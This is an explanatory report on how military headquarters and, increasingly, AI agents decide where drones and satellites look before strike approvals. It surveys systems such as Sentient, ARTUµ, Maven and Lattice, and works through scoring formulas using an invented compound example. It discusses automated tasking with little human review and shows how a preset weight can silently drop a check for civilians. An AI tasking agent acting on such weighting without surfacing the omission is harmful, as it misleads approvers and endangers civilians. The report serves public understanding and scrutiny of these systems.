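# AI-directed sensor tasking and the evidence behind military strike approvals

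## How militaries decide where sensors look before a strike

Sensor tasking means ordering a particular drone, satellite or intercept team to observe a particular place, person or signal at a particular time. Armed forces do this for many purposes, including gathering evidence for the person who decides whether to approve a strike. This approver works largely from a target file, which contains the evidence and assessments that staff put forward about one proposed target. Much of the file comes from looks, each of which is one observation of one place, person or signal by one sensor over one period. Somebody chose each look over other possible ones.

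Staff officers have long decided where sensors look, with some help from software. Developers are now building tasking agents that choose for themselves where a sensor looks next, but these agents are joining a process that armed forces designed for people.

Most of what outsiders know about that process comes from doctrine, the manuals that set out how military staff should work, though practice in a busy headquarters may differ. Some doctrine is not public. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cites throughout a joint American manual that readers need a military access card to open, and a standards catalogue lists the October 2022 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* as restricted. One of the more detailed open accounts is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*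 (2023). The Ministry labels it exploratory, though British policy is to adopt NATO doctrine wherever possible.

In this invented example, a militia has been firing rockets at a supply road. The headquarters responsible for the road suspects that one of the militia's cells lives in a walled compound at the edge of a nearby town. The headquarters has one drone, and a satellite passes over occasionally. An approver must decide by evening whether to strike, because the cell, if there is one, may leave after dark.

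### From a question to an order

The request starts with the commander, who wants to know who is attacking the road and where they are. The US Army calls a question this important a priority intelligence requirement. Its Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin presents the answers as the product of collection management, the staff work of turning commanders' questions into orders for sensors and deciding which questions get scarce sensor time.

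A camera cannot directly answer "who is attacking the road?", so staff break it into smaller questions that a sensor could help to settle. Do armed men go in and out of the compound? Does a truck leave shortly before the rockets fly and come back afterwards? Does a phone that the militia uses transmit from inside the walls? Do families live there? British staff call the items on such a list essential elements of information. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that one item may generate many requirements for different sensors. A single observation may also serve several items. The list shapes the evidence, because if staff wrote down only the first three questions, a whole day of collection could pass without anybody looking for signs of families, such as washing lines or children.

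Deciding where sensors look involves two jobs, which British doctrine and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 2-01* both call collection requirements management and collection operations management.

Requirements management staff decide which questions deserve sensor time. They check that each request comes from someone entitled to make it and that no past or planned collection already answers it. A sound request has tight limits in time and space and a clear outcome, so they send back requests that are vague or unrealistic. For example, they would reject "Watch the compound" but would probably accept "Report armed people and vehicles using the main gate between 0600 and 1800," although that request does not cover the back wall. They then rank the remaining requests by the commander's intent and priorities, and match them to the sensors that could meet them.

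Operations management decides which aircraft and sensor will get the answer, when the aircraft arrives and what takes over when it leaves. Staff in the units that control the sensors make these choices, weighing the range to the target, the weather and light, the terrain, and the threat to the aircraft. Their job overlaps with that of requirements staff, who may specify anything from a broad type of sensor, such as airborne imagery, to one named sensor on one named platform. At low levels of command, the same person may do both jobs. Requirements decisions can still leave a question with no sensor at all, and operations staff cannot make up for that, however skilled they are.

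The first group gives the second a ranked list of collection tasks, and the units write their orders from that list. In the example, the order sends the drone to watch the main gate.

### Every look granted is another refused

The UK Ministry of Defence writes that "there is rarely sufficient ISR [intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance] resource to satisfy all requirements." The collection manager assigns sensors to requests in order of priority until none remain, and the other requests go unmet. Even the highest-ranked request can fail if no suitable sensor is free, in which case the staff may ask a higher or neighbouring headquarters for help. When a request loses on priority, the staff tell the requester and, if it is still wanted, carry it into the next planning cycle, which is too late for a strike decision due that evening.

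Planners count in task lines, each typically a 24-hour block of one capability. The Ministry illustrates this with an uncrewed aircraft that can spend 12 hours on its mission, so filling one task line takes two missions in sequence. If the drone in the example has the same endurance, a single flight covers half a day at most, and only if no other request outranks this one. While the drone is overhead, its sensor can stare at one spot or sweep a larger area, but sweeping interrupts coverage of any one spot.

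Collection managers can have a drone film less important targets on its way to an important one, and they can give a sensor with spare capacity extra tasks that do not interfere with its main one. The Ministry warns against relying on this spare capacity for anything that needs an assured result.

Suppose the headquarters also asked for an intercept team to listen for the phone, but the team was busy with a higher-ranking request. Suppose too that there is a second compound across the river, which the drone cannot watch while it watches the first. The evidence about the militia now has two gaps, which result from a priority list and not from anything about who lives in the compounds.

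### From raw data to a target file

A sensor delivers raw data. British doctrine divides the rest of the work into processing, which puts the data into a usable form, exploitation, which draws meaning from it, and dissemination, which gets the result to whoever needs it. Exploitation can describe an object at increasing levels of detail. Detecting it means establishing that something is there, recognising it means saying that it is a motor vehicle, classifying it means saying that it is a car, and identifying it means naming the make and model with some confidence. A file that mentions a particular white pickup at the gate therefore rests on a more detailed observation than one that mentions only "a vehicle".

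Much of the collected data goes unused at this stage. Cook (2021), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations*, cites an American advisory board that acknowledged in 2008 that analysts never reviewed much of the data, and a 2014 RAND Corporation estimate that they had access to as little as 5 percent of it. This evidence is old, and automated image analysis has since advanced a long way, but a related risk remains. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, sensors on most platforms collect more material by accident than they were ordered to collect, and there is an "inherent danger" that people discard it, which could include a drone's footage of the family at the back wall.

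Analysts combine looks in two ways that recur in strike files. They use many looks at one place or person to build a pattern of life, which describes regular habits such as who comes and goes, at what hours, and in which vehicles. The pattern covers only the hours observed, so twelve hours of daytime video can't show a night routine. Analysts also use tipping and cueing, in which a detection by one sensor directs another sensor to the same place. For example, after a satellite image shows a truck parked against a compound wall, staff might move a drone to examine it.

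The staff who assemble the target file also influence where sensors look. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, targeting staff recommend collection that would help them develop targets. They need specific material because even a basic file must establish the target's identification, location, function, significance and description. A proposed target stays on a list of candidates until it passes validation. Intelligence staff first carry out quality control, assessing the accuracy of the supporting intelligence. Operations staff then lead the validation, checking that the target fits the commander's objectives and the law, and that the sources are accurate and credible. A validated target can then go onto a prioritised list. The approver of the engagement is a commander who holds what NATO calls target engagement authority, or someone to whom that commander has delegated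 it.

Both checks concern the evidence that staff have used. Neither of NATO's definitions mentions coverage, the share of the relevant places or times that sensors observed. A file could therefore contain only accurate reports from credible sources and still describe just one side of a building. An alert officer can ask about coverage, and NATO expects its legal advisers to make specific requests for intelligence during the process.

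The same difficulty affects positive identification, which is less conclusive than its name suggests. NATO defines it as recognition, based on observation and analysis of a target's characteristics, that gives "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective. Verifying this is a legal duty as well as a step in doctrine. Positive identification has two components, function and location. The compound's location is easy to establish because it is fixed, but its function is disputed. Video can show men with rifles at the gate without showing whether they are militiamen, policemen or private guards.

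### Planned and fleeting targets

The process described so far assumes that there is time to complete it. NATO and its partners call this deliberate targeting, and they call targeting under time pressure dynamic targeting. The Australian Defence Force's *Targeting* (2022) replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic" to match its allies.

A planned target has been through quality control and validation and is on a list. Forces may strike it at a set time, or hold it on call until they find it. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff found or selected too late for the plan, and targets that nobody expected. It usually happens within the current 24 hours. The US Air Force warns against equating planned targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. The compound is a fixed building, but it may need dynamic targeting because the people whose presence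 would make it a target could be gone by midnight. The most urgent cases include time-sensitive targets, which the Air Force describes as "fleeting" and as demanding an immediate response. NATO accepts that engaging them may mean taking more risk.

Sensor tasking speeds up in the same way. In deliberate tasking, staff finish the task list before anyone flies. During a mission, they redirect a sensor from another task. They commonly arrange this over secure chat with a standard eight-line request, and a collection manager with the authority to decide weighs the new task against the current plan. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to record the decision and, where possible, add the detail afterwards. Staff can therefore observe a fleeting target quickly, but the other task loses sensor time, and people who might have asked for a different look have less time to do so.

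### Why moving targets strain the process

In *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets*, Flanagan, Lungulescu and Richey (2024) argue that the American system relies too much on targets having a fixed location, as a compound does. The three work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They point out that American agencies identify what they want to observe by reference numbers for static locations, and that scheduling systems divide sensor time among fixed places.

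How often sensors need to look at a ship depends on what it is doing. While it lies in port, an occasional look confirms that it is still there. On a straight course in the open ocean, it needs more looks to check that it has not turned. When it manoeuvres in crowded waters, it may need frequent looks from several kinds of sensor to tell it apart from the ships around it. Choosing the mix is hard because some sensors locate objects well but confuse similar ones, others identify objects well but locate them poorly, and those that do both tend to cover too little area for a search.

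The right mix of sensors often belongs to several organisations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts nine intelligence organisations inside the US Department of Defense alone, including separate agencies for signals, imagery and reconnaissance satellites. Flanagan and colleagues write that when a request crosses from one tasking authority to another, approval can take so long that "the target is likely gone". The usual workarounds each have a weakness. Planners can list every place the target might go, but this works only if the places are few and the target's behaviour is familiar. They can schedule a chosen sensor at regular intervals, but this fails when the target does something that doesn't suit the sensor or the timetable. They can also combine sensors, which may well work best but is the hardest to coordinate.

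The MITRE proposal would instead split the work between an "orchestrator", which would decide when and where a look would be most useful, and a "scheduler", which would find a sensor to make it. People, machines or a mixture could fill either role. For each class of target, activity and environment, the sensor owners would approve in advance the types of sensor, the frequency of looks and the maximum share of sensors that one target could take up. The orchestrator could then arrange hand-offs from sensor to sensor ("Tip-to-Cue" strategies) without asking permission each time. An urgent look likely to yield much new information about a moderately important target could go ahead of a routine look at a more important one.

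Flanagan and colleagues make an engineering argument and report no trial of it, though they suggest starting with a pilot on commercial shipping. Their diagnosis that approvals are slow and schedules are tied to places is plausible, and it explains the appeal of handing the orchestrator's job to software. But their scheme starts from a list of desired targets. It reduces uncertainty about where a known target is and what it is doing. It does not address whether the target belongs on the list, which is the question that matters for the compound.

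### The file at evening

By evening the approver has a few hours of video of the main gate, one or two satellite images, and nothing from the intercept team. The approver could take this to mean that the phone was silent, when in fact nobody listened to it. The file omits the back wall because the request named the gate, and the second compound because there was only one drone. When such gaps consistently favor one conclusion, they produce collection bias, a systematic difference between the evidence gathered and the evidence that an even-handed search would have gathered. This bias can arise even when everyone acts in good faith and every report in the file is true.

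The strike then depends partly on whether the approver can see the collection bias in the file and, if so, can correct it with another look or a delay before the time to decide runs out.

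## Which systems now choose where sensors look

In the example of the compound, people made every choice that left a gap in the target file. Software could take over any of those choices, and public descriptions of military AI are often vague about which ones it makes. If a program only finds a free satellite for a request that a person has written, that person still decides what to find out. A program that detects a gap in what analysts know and sends a sensor to fill it makes that decision as well. Some of the best-known targeting software appears only to sort data that sensors have already delivered.

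The difference affects how people can trace collection bias. If software only schedules sensors, an approver who wonders why nobody watched the back wall can ask the person who wrote the request. But if it also generates the request, the explanation lies in the program and whatever its designers and users gave it.

### Sentient

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the American agency that builds and operates spy satellites, has been working on the more ambitious kind of software for at least a decade. It called the research programme Sentient. In 2019 it released several partly redacted papers about the programme.

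The NRO (2016) listed four core functions for Sentient in its September talking points. Data ingest and processing establishes what information already exists about a situation. Sense-making determines what that information means and what else analysts need to know. Orchestrated collection searches for the best coordinated set of observations to fill those gaps. The framework and human/machine interface covers how the software and its users interact.

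Linking sense-making to orchestrated collection would make Sentient a tasking agent, because its analysis would directly produce orders for sensors. The NRO wanted to replace the usual sequence of requests, rankings and orders with a cycle that learns from its results, and to run tasking, collection and processing "at machine speed".

According to the NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019), the software would draw on intelligence priorities, historical knowledge, known signatures and patterns, and the status and performance of the available sensors. It would catalogue normal patterns of activity and detect departures from them. The NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), a summary the agency had classified as secret, describes an automated tipping and cueing system that orders collection according to what is feasible. The agency justified the system by citing growing demands for intelligence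 and falling staff numbers.

People kept a substantial part of the work. The NRO trained analysts to develop "mission threads", which break a problem into the signs a sensor might detect, the collectors that might suit and the strategies for aiming them. A mission thread resembles the list of smaller questions that staff draw up in the ordinary process, and it probably has the same weakness, because the software would have no instruction to look for anything the analyst left out.

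It is unclear from the released papers whether an analyst could cancel a single photograph. The NRO promised to involve analysts throughout the cycle, but a person can hardly approve each order in a process that runs at machine speed. The agency also described a visual display on which analysts could interact with the program and understand its automated decisions. That would help them work out why a satellite had photographed one building and not its neighbour.

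All three papers present Sentient as research and development. The offer of user accounts, training and access to collected imagery suggests that some analysts outside the development team could already use it. None of them describes a specific observation that Sentient ordered, or a strike that followed from one.

### The U-2 flight of 2020

In a test flight on 15 December 2020, an algorithm named ARTUµ controlled the radar on a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, during a simulated missile strike. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the algorithm's main job was to find enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for threatening aircraft. Both tasks needed the same radar. The crew handed the radar over to ARTUµ after take-off, and the algorithm operated it using what it had learned from more than half a million simulated training runs.

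The algorithm, ARTUµ, had to decide when the U-2's radar should search for launchers and when it should protect the aircraft. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote that ARTUµ made the final decision and the pilot could not override it. According to his account, quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020), engineers adapted µZero, an algorithm that can play chess, Go and video games without prior knowledge of the rules. They gave it full control of the radar and switched off its access to the plane's other subsystems.

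The pilot called the algorithm's role "very narrow", though he thought it had performed well at the tasks it received. Officials had built the scenario carefully and set ARTUµ against another computer algorithm. Neither the Air Force nor The War Zone gives a figure for how often it used the radar well. The launchers were part of an exercise, so no one had to rely on its findings to approve a strike. The flight is good evidence that the Air Force could give software control of a real sensor and fly the mission, but it provides little evidence about whether the software would have searched fairly in a town full of civilians.

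### American satellites in 2026

The NRO now has a stronger reason to automate than it had when it wrote the Sentient papers. In a May 2026 speech, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, Chris Scolese, then the agency's outgoing director, said it had added more than 200 satellites in two years (Scolese, 2026). He warned that the growing fleet will exceed what human operators can effectively manage.

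In December 2025 Major General Chris Povak, the agency's deputy director, said that it had introduced automation into "orchestration", which means scheduling satellites for specific tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* also quotes him as saying that the days of people "in the loop, on the loop, doing manual processes are gone". A person in the loop must act before the process can continue, while a person on the loop supervises it and can step in. Povak was talking about running a large fleet and handling its data, not about strike policy, but his remark suggests that he expects few people to examine individual scheduling decisions.

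People outside the agency still supply many of the requests. The NRO (2025) told industry that its new constellation of smaller satellites lets combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, task it directly. This gives the commands more control over the timing and tempo of collection. In April 2026 the NRO (2026) announced that the constellation was operational and that it was training the commands to task it.

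The agency said in the same announcement that AI and machine learning enable the satellites to conduct "adaptive tasking", but it didn't define the term. It could mean a minor change, such as moving a photograph to a later pass because of cloud, or a consequential one, such as picking a new vehicle to follow. The published collection counts don't clarify much. Povak counted more than 160,000 collections by early December 2025, but the NRO later claimed more than 400,000 for 2025 alone. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless the agency counted different things.

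Operators used to control each NRO satellite individually from the ground. In September 2025 Scolese described the system the NRO wants next, in which a user would ask a question in plain English and AI would work out which sensors across the whole constellation to point, at what angles and when. Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* reports his example of a user asking how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. He also mentioned Big Impact, a pair of small research satellites that were testing autonomous operation in orbit.

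A request to count ships leaves open whether to count at noon or at night, whether to include vessels in harbour, and how many passes to make before reporting a number. In Scolese's design, the software would largely settle those points. If a headquarters asked the same system whether a militia cell lived in the compound, it would, perhaps without noticing, be letting the software choose whether to watch the gate or the back wall.

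By May 2026, Scolese said, the agency was fielding part of this design, an "agentic AI framework" to coordinate actions across its systems and query data across its own tools and outside sources. It was also experimenting with an interface that turns plain-language questions into system requests. As a next step, he said, collection agents "will help monitor key information gaps and drive dynamic collection" against urgent military priorities. That is close to what the NRO had wanted from Sentient ten years earlier. The Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, would still set the priorities, but the agents would help identify the gaps and direct sensors at them.

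Scolese said it is straightforward to verify that a tasking algorithm meets its requirements and delivers the expected output, but showing that an AI system has found the best solution "remains difficult". In the case of the compound, a tester can confirm that a satellite photographed the gate on time and in enough detail. To prove that the gate was the best place to look, the tester would need to know what the satellite would have seen everywhere else. Scolese's own example was the fusion of data from several sources, where nature or an adversary may have obscured the measurements and nobody can check the answer immediately.

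The NRO has responded partly by building an environment to test such models. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) lists satellite tasking among the uses of the models tested there. Scolese also called the explainability of AI a major concern and an open area of research. Even after thorough testing, an agency may be unable to explain to an approver why a model chose one observation over another.

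Even with more satellites, the NRO still has to choose between requests. In August 2026 Bill Adkins, its second-in-command, said its capability was considerable but "not infinite", and that it must be able to reprioritise quickly as crises and threats arise (NRO, 2026). Some requests will therefore still be refused, and software will make more of those refusals if it takes over more of the scheduling.

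### Agent Network and Maven

The Pentagon's other prominent AI projects support a stage closer to strike approval and, as publicly described, work mainly with data that sensors have already collected. The clearest example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in 2026. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department's digital and AI office leads the project with three combatant commands, and the contractors include the data-analysis company Palantir and a smaller firm called Lumbra.

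The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Neither its release nor Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an independent report on the launch, mentions sensor tasking, so the documented function is scanning. But the assurance about targets would still hold if the department later let an agent request another drone pass, because that request would neither select nor strike a target.

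Software that only reads existing data can also influence where people look next. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. People planned the boarding, but they had the software's output when they chose the ship. An agent that sends a commander a list of suspicious compounds could similarly influence where drones are sent.

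Such influence may be hard to track. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that monitoring how every agent performs is a major challenge, and Defense One added that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official has no direct connection with Agent Network and was speaking generally about the many agents that offices across the department are starting to deploy.

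Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for targeting, is further along and already in use. Its chief contractor is Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then pick a detected target and compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm ranks those options, and the user gives the order.

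So the software helps choose what to strike with, which is a different decision from choosing what to observe. CSIS says the interface allows "user tasking", but the phrase most naturally means that a person assigns the task. The closest example of a tasking agent in its account comes from a March 2026 Palantir blog post, in which a language-model agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. Those steps could include another look, but CSIS gives no instance of the agent recommending one, and it describes no function by which Maven itself decides where a sensor points.

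Users can also build tools on top of Maven, so its functions may change without the announcement of a new system. In November 2026 an Army captain said his task force works with military units to build such tools on several platforms, including Maven. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives the examples of an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 and another that speeds up writing incident reports, but neither chooses where sensors look.

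### Lattice and orders in plain language

Lattice, a command-and-control product from the American defence company Anduril, comes closer to sensor tasking than Maven does. It combines data from drones, cameras, radars and surveillance towers into a single picture. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), drawing on Anduril's own description, reports that Lattice can recommend sending a drone to collect more information when the incoming data are degraded or confidence is low. Lattice can also turn decisions into orders for any connected asset, crewed or uncrewed.

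Lattice is documented as recommending where to look next and having the means to carry out that look. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, does not establish whether an operator must approve each look or can let Lattice send the drone by itself. She finds no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model. Since the description comes from the company that makes Lattice, it is best read as a claim about what the product can do, not as a record of how any army has set it up.

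Under the rule for sending the drone, a blurred figure at the main gate might get a second look because it would produce a low-confidence reading. An unwatched back wall would produce no reading, and Davidovic does not report the design details that determine whether Lattice would detect the missing view.

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software to direct autonomous vehicles. As Davidovic quotes the announcement, the unit wanted commanders to use plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. She thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to do this and possibly the only one. That is a reasonable inference from the wording, but the announcement shows what the Pentagon wanted to buy, not that such a system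 has been fielded. Many autonomous vehicles carry sensors, so software that directs the vehicles could end up choosing where the sensors look, even if its users thought of it as a way to move drones.

Davidovic, who argues that such agents displace human judgment, describes what a language model would add. In older systems, programmers had to anticipate the goals that determine which data matter, such as detecting anything that crosses a perimeter. During an operation, a commander could tell a language-model agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would break the request into steps, task a sensor, examine the result and task another sensor if the result was still too uncertain.

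An agent like that needs a stopping rule, which determines when it stops collecting and passes on its answer. Suppose a headquarters told it to find out whether the militia's cell was in the compound, and its stopping rule was 90 percent confidence that the cell was there. It would keep ordering looks until some combination of them produced that level of confidence or time ran out. A person might have set the figure months earlier for a different kind of target. Davidovic says language-model agents can do these things, but concedes that it is unclear how far militaries have got with them.

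### Systems outside the United States

Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, reports that Chinese aerospace researchers unveiled the Air Target Agent System in April 2026. It combines large language models with agents that break a complex task into parts, select algorithms, coordinate the work and recover from failures without human intervention. Its developers want satellite surveillance systems not only to recognise objects in images but also to draw conclusions and act on them.

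The steps that Kong lists are for analyzing imagery, though the word "targeting" in the headline could give the impression that the system aims satellites. An agent that decides which algorithm should search a photograph for aircraft has taken over an analyst's job, but not the collection manager's job of deciding what to photograph. "Acting" on a conclusion might one day include ordering another image, but that is speculation about a system still at the research stage. Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the researchers, said the team would explore deployment in larger-scale, real applications.

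Broader claims about foreign militaries are harder to use as evidence of AI sensor tasking. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting sophisticated AI decision-support systems for work ranging from logistics to disinformation and cyber operations. That category is too broad to show whether people or software choose where sensors look. A ministry could use AI to propose thousands of targets while staff officers plan every drone route, or it could automate the routes and have people pick the targets.

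### Systems, decisions and status

In this table, "fielded" means a source describes military or intelligence users working with the system, and "announced" means officials have stated a plan or opened a project.

| System | Decision automated | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | What further information to seek, and which sensors should collect it, within mission threads that analysts develop | Research programme in the papers released in 2019 | NRO; NRO; NRO |
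| ARTUµ | Whether a U-2's radar hunted for launchers or watched for threats | Tested once, in December 2020, against simulated launchers | U.S. Air Force; The War Zone |
| NRO satellite scheduling | Part of the choice of which satellite performs a task and when; "adaptive tasking" undefined | Fielded | Air & Space Forces Magazine; NRO |
| NRO agentic framework | Coordination of actions and data queries across NRO systems | Being fielded in May 2026 | Scolese |
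| NRO collection agents | Monitoring of information gaps and direction of sensors to fill them | Announced | Scolese |
| Agent Network | Which findings in existing data become options for a commander; no sensor tasking documented | Launched in 2026, with testing to continue during development and fielding | Department of War; Defense One |
| Maven Smart System | Labelling of possible targets and ranking of ways to strike them; no automated choice of looks documented | Fielded | CSIS |
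| Lattice | Recommendation to send a drone for more data, and transmission of orders to connected assets | Commercial product; developer's claims | Davidovic |
| Orchestrator prize | Translation of plain-language commands into tasks for autonomous vehicles | Announced in January 2026 | Davidovic |
| Air Target Agent System (China) | Choice of algorithms and order of work in analysing satellite imagery | Research, unveiled in April 2026 | Kong |

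## How software ranks the possible looks

Published accounts of Sentient and Lattice describe what the software decides but not the calculation it uses to rank possible looks. Research papers give such calculations, mostly for simulated satellites, aircraft and robots. We cannot tell from these papers which formula a fielded tasking agent uses, but they are a reasonable guide to what a military version would contain, because laboratories that do defence research for the US government have built prototypes using much the same mathematics as civilian engineers.

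### Priority-weighted scheduling

The method closest to ordinary collection management starts with a list of requests, each with a value that somebody has assigned. The software also needs to know which sensors can see which places, at what times, and how long each sensor takes to turn from one target to the next. It then searches for the timetable with the highest total value:

total value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

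Here p is the value of a request, and x is 1 if the timetable includes that request and 0 if it does not.

*EOS-Bench* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 scheduling algorithms across 2,500 simulated cases of civil satellites photographing the ground. Each request had a location, a value from 1 to 10 and a viewing time of 5 to 15 seconds. In small cases, such as 3 satellites and 100 requests, an exact solver that looks for the provably best timetable did well, but it often hit its time limit as the planning period grew. With 100 satellites and 2,000 requests, search methods that repeatedly revise a draft timetable produced the best results. Simple rules that add one request at a time were faster but collected less value.

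Extra satellites helped only up to a point. When the targets were real cities, the exact solver completed about 54 percent of requests with one satellite, and most algorithms levelled off near 84 percent with 20. Requests also competed more heavily for the same moments when targets were close together. For 100 satellites and 500 requests over a day, a measure of this competition rose from 0.142 for scattered targets to 0.650 for regional clusters. Requests around a single town would be packed far more tightly than those clusters.

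This method usually fails because the values stay the same whatever the sensors find. If staff gave the main gate a 9 and the back wall a 2, and both needed the drone at the same hour, the software would choose the gate even if yesterday's video had already settled who uses it. The score also gives credit just for taking a picture. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark awards a fixed value for each observation the satellite makes, although in practice image quality and timing affect what it is worth. They also leave out cloud and failed observations, so their completion rates are probably higher than a real fleet would achieve.

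### Information gain

Information gain ranks a look by how much it should reduce uncertainty, so a question that analysts have already settled scores close to zero. The software needs the sensor's error rates and a prior, which is the probability of an answer before the look. *Near-optimal Active Reconstruction* (2025) gives the standard definition:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the unknown fact and Y is the sensor's report. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", it is

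H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, measured as entropy, is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain from a look is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterwards.

Suppose the headquarters in the compound example has two hours of drone time left and three possible one-hour looks. Look A would check whether the compound is hostile, and staff put the prior at 0.5. Look B would check the same for the second compound across the river, with a prior of 0.1. Look C would check whether civilians are in the first compound, with a prior of 0.3. The sensor detects what is there with probability 0.9 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.2. For simplicity, the drone can make each look only once, and the result of one look gives no information about the other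 two questions.

For look A, the calculation runs as follows:

- The chance of a positive report is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
- After a positive report, the probability that the compound is hostile is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818, which leaves 0.684 bits of uncertainty.
- After a negative report, it is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.111, which leaves 0.503 bits.
- The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.684 + 0.45 × 0.503 = 0.603 bits.
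- The information gain is 1.000 − 0.603 = 0.397 bits.

The same steps for looks B and C give these results, in bits:

| Look | Prior | Uncertainty before | Average uncertainty after | Information gain | Score if civilians count for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: is the compound hostile? | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.397 | 0.397 |
| B: is the second compound hostile? | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.324 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
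| C: are civilians in the compound? | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.551 | 0.330 | 0.066 |

With equal weights, the software assigns its two hours to A and C. Ranking by information gain does not favor finding the compound hostile, because it counts the reduction in uncertainty whether a report lowers the probability to 0.111 or raises it to 0.818. In this respect, it is fairer than a rule that rewards detections.

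Richards, Patel and colleagues (2019) at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, built this score into an auction in *Autonomous Multi-Platform Sensor Scheduling for Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*. Each sensor calculates how much it would contribute by doing each available task, and submits those figures as bids. A program acting as auctioneer picks the combination with the highest total and repeats the process as new reports arrive. The bid for identifying targets is the expected drop in entropy, and the bid for tracking them is the expected reduction in the area where each target might be.

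In their demonstration, three sensing agents followed ten simulated targets, and the areas of uncertainty visibly shrank. The demonstration used the tracking score because the team had only partly implemented the identification mission, and it did not compare the auction with any other method. The design also assumes that something else has already reported each target, so the auction can direct a sensor to a known truck but cannot search the town for an unknown one unless somebody adds search tasks.

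Calculating information gain for many places at once takes a lot of computing, which has limited its use during missions. *Schur-MI* (Jakkala, O'Kane and Akella, 2026) reduces that computing by reusing intermediate results from one planning step to the next. On real data about the depth of lakes or seabeds, the method ran up to 12.7 times faster than the standard calculation. It was also used to steer a robotic boat that changed its route as measurements came in. These results make it more plausible that a drone could re-rank its looks in flight, but they concern speed and do not establish that the ranking serves the person who relies on the result.

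The ranking is only as good as the priors and error rates that go into it. Looks B and C use the same sensor, so their scores differ only because their priors differ. If someone had entered a civilian prior below 0.1, look C would have ranked below look B even with equal weights. A question that nobody entered, such as whether the men at the gate are policemen, gets no score.

### A weight can remove the civilian check

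Ranking looks by information gain alone gives a bit of information about civilians the same value as a bit about anything else, which few commanders would want. Designers therefore multiply each gain by a weight. *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management* (Newman and DeSena, 2013) describes prototypes at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that scaled the information available about each target by "subjective priority factors".

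Suppose that months earlier, staff set up the software to find rocket crews and gave questions about civilian presence a weight of 0.2. Look C now scores 0.2 × 0.330 = 0.066. Look B, still at 0.145, replaces it, and the drone spends its second hour across the river. Any civilian weight below about 0.44 would have had the same effect, because C would still score below B.

A weight set in advance can remove a civilian check even when the sensor and classifier make no errors. Here, the approver loses a look that would have moved the probability of civilians in the compound from 30 percent to either 66 percent or 5 percent. Both reports that reach the target file may still be true, and testing the sensor or the classifier would not reveal the omission.

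Staff may set a low weight for a good reason, such as another team watching for civilians or a fresh report about them. But that knowledge belongs in the prior, where it lowers the score only as far as it settles the question. If staff put it in the weight instead, the check stays at the bottom of the list even after the report is out of date. A designer who wants a look for civilians regardless of its score can require one with a rule. The optimisation method that Richards and colleagues use accepts fixed constraints, such as a limit on how often a sensor may work, and a minimum of one look at C would take the same mathematical form.

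### Planning under uncertainty

Scoring looks only for the next hour leaves out which ones will still be possible in the hour after. Suppose the drone can recognise signs of families (look C) only in the first hour, before dusk, but can judge whether the compound is hostile (looks A and B) in either hour. With equal weights, software that takes the best look available now chooses A first. C is then no longer possible, so it chooses B, for a total of about 0.54 bits. Software that plans both hours together chooses C and then A, for a total of about 0.73 bits.

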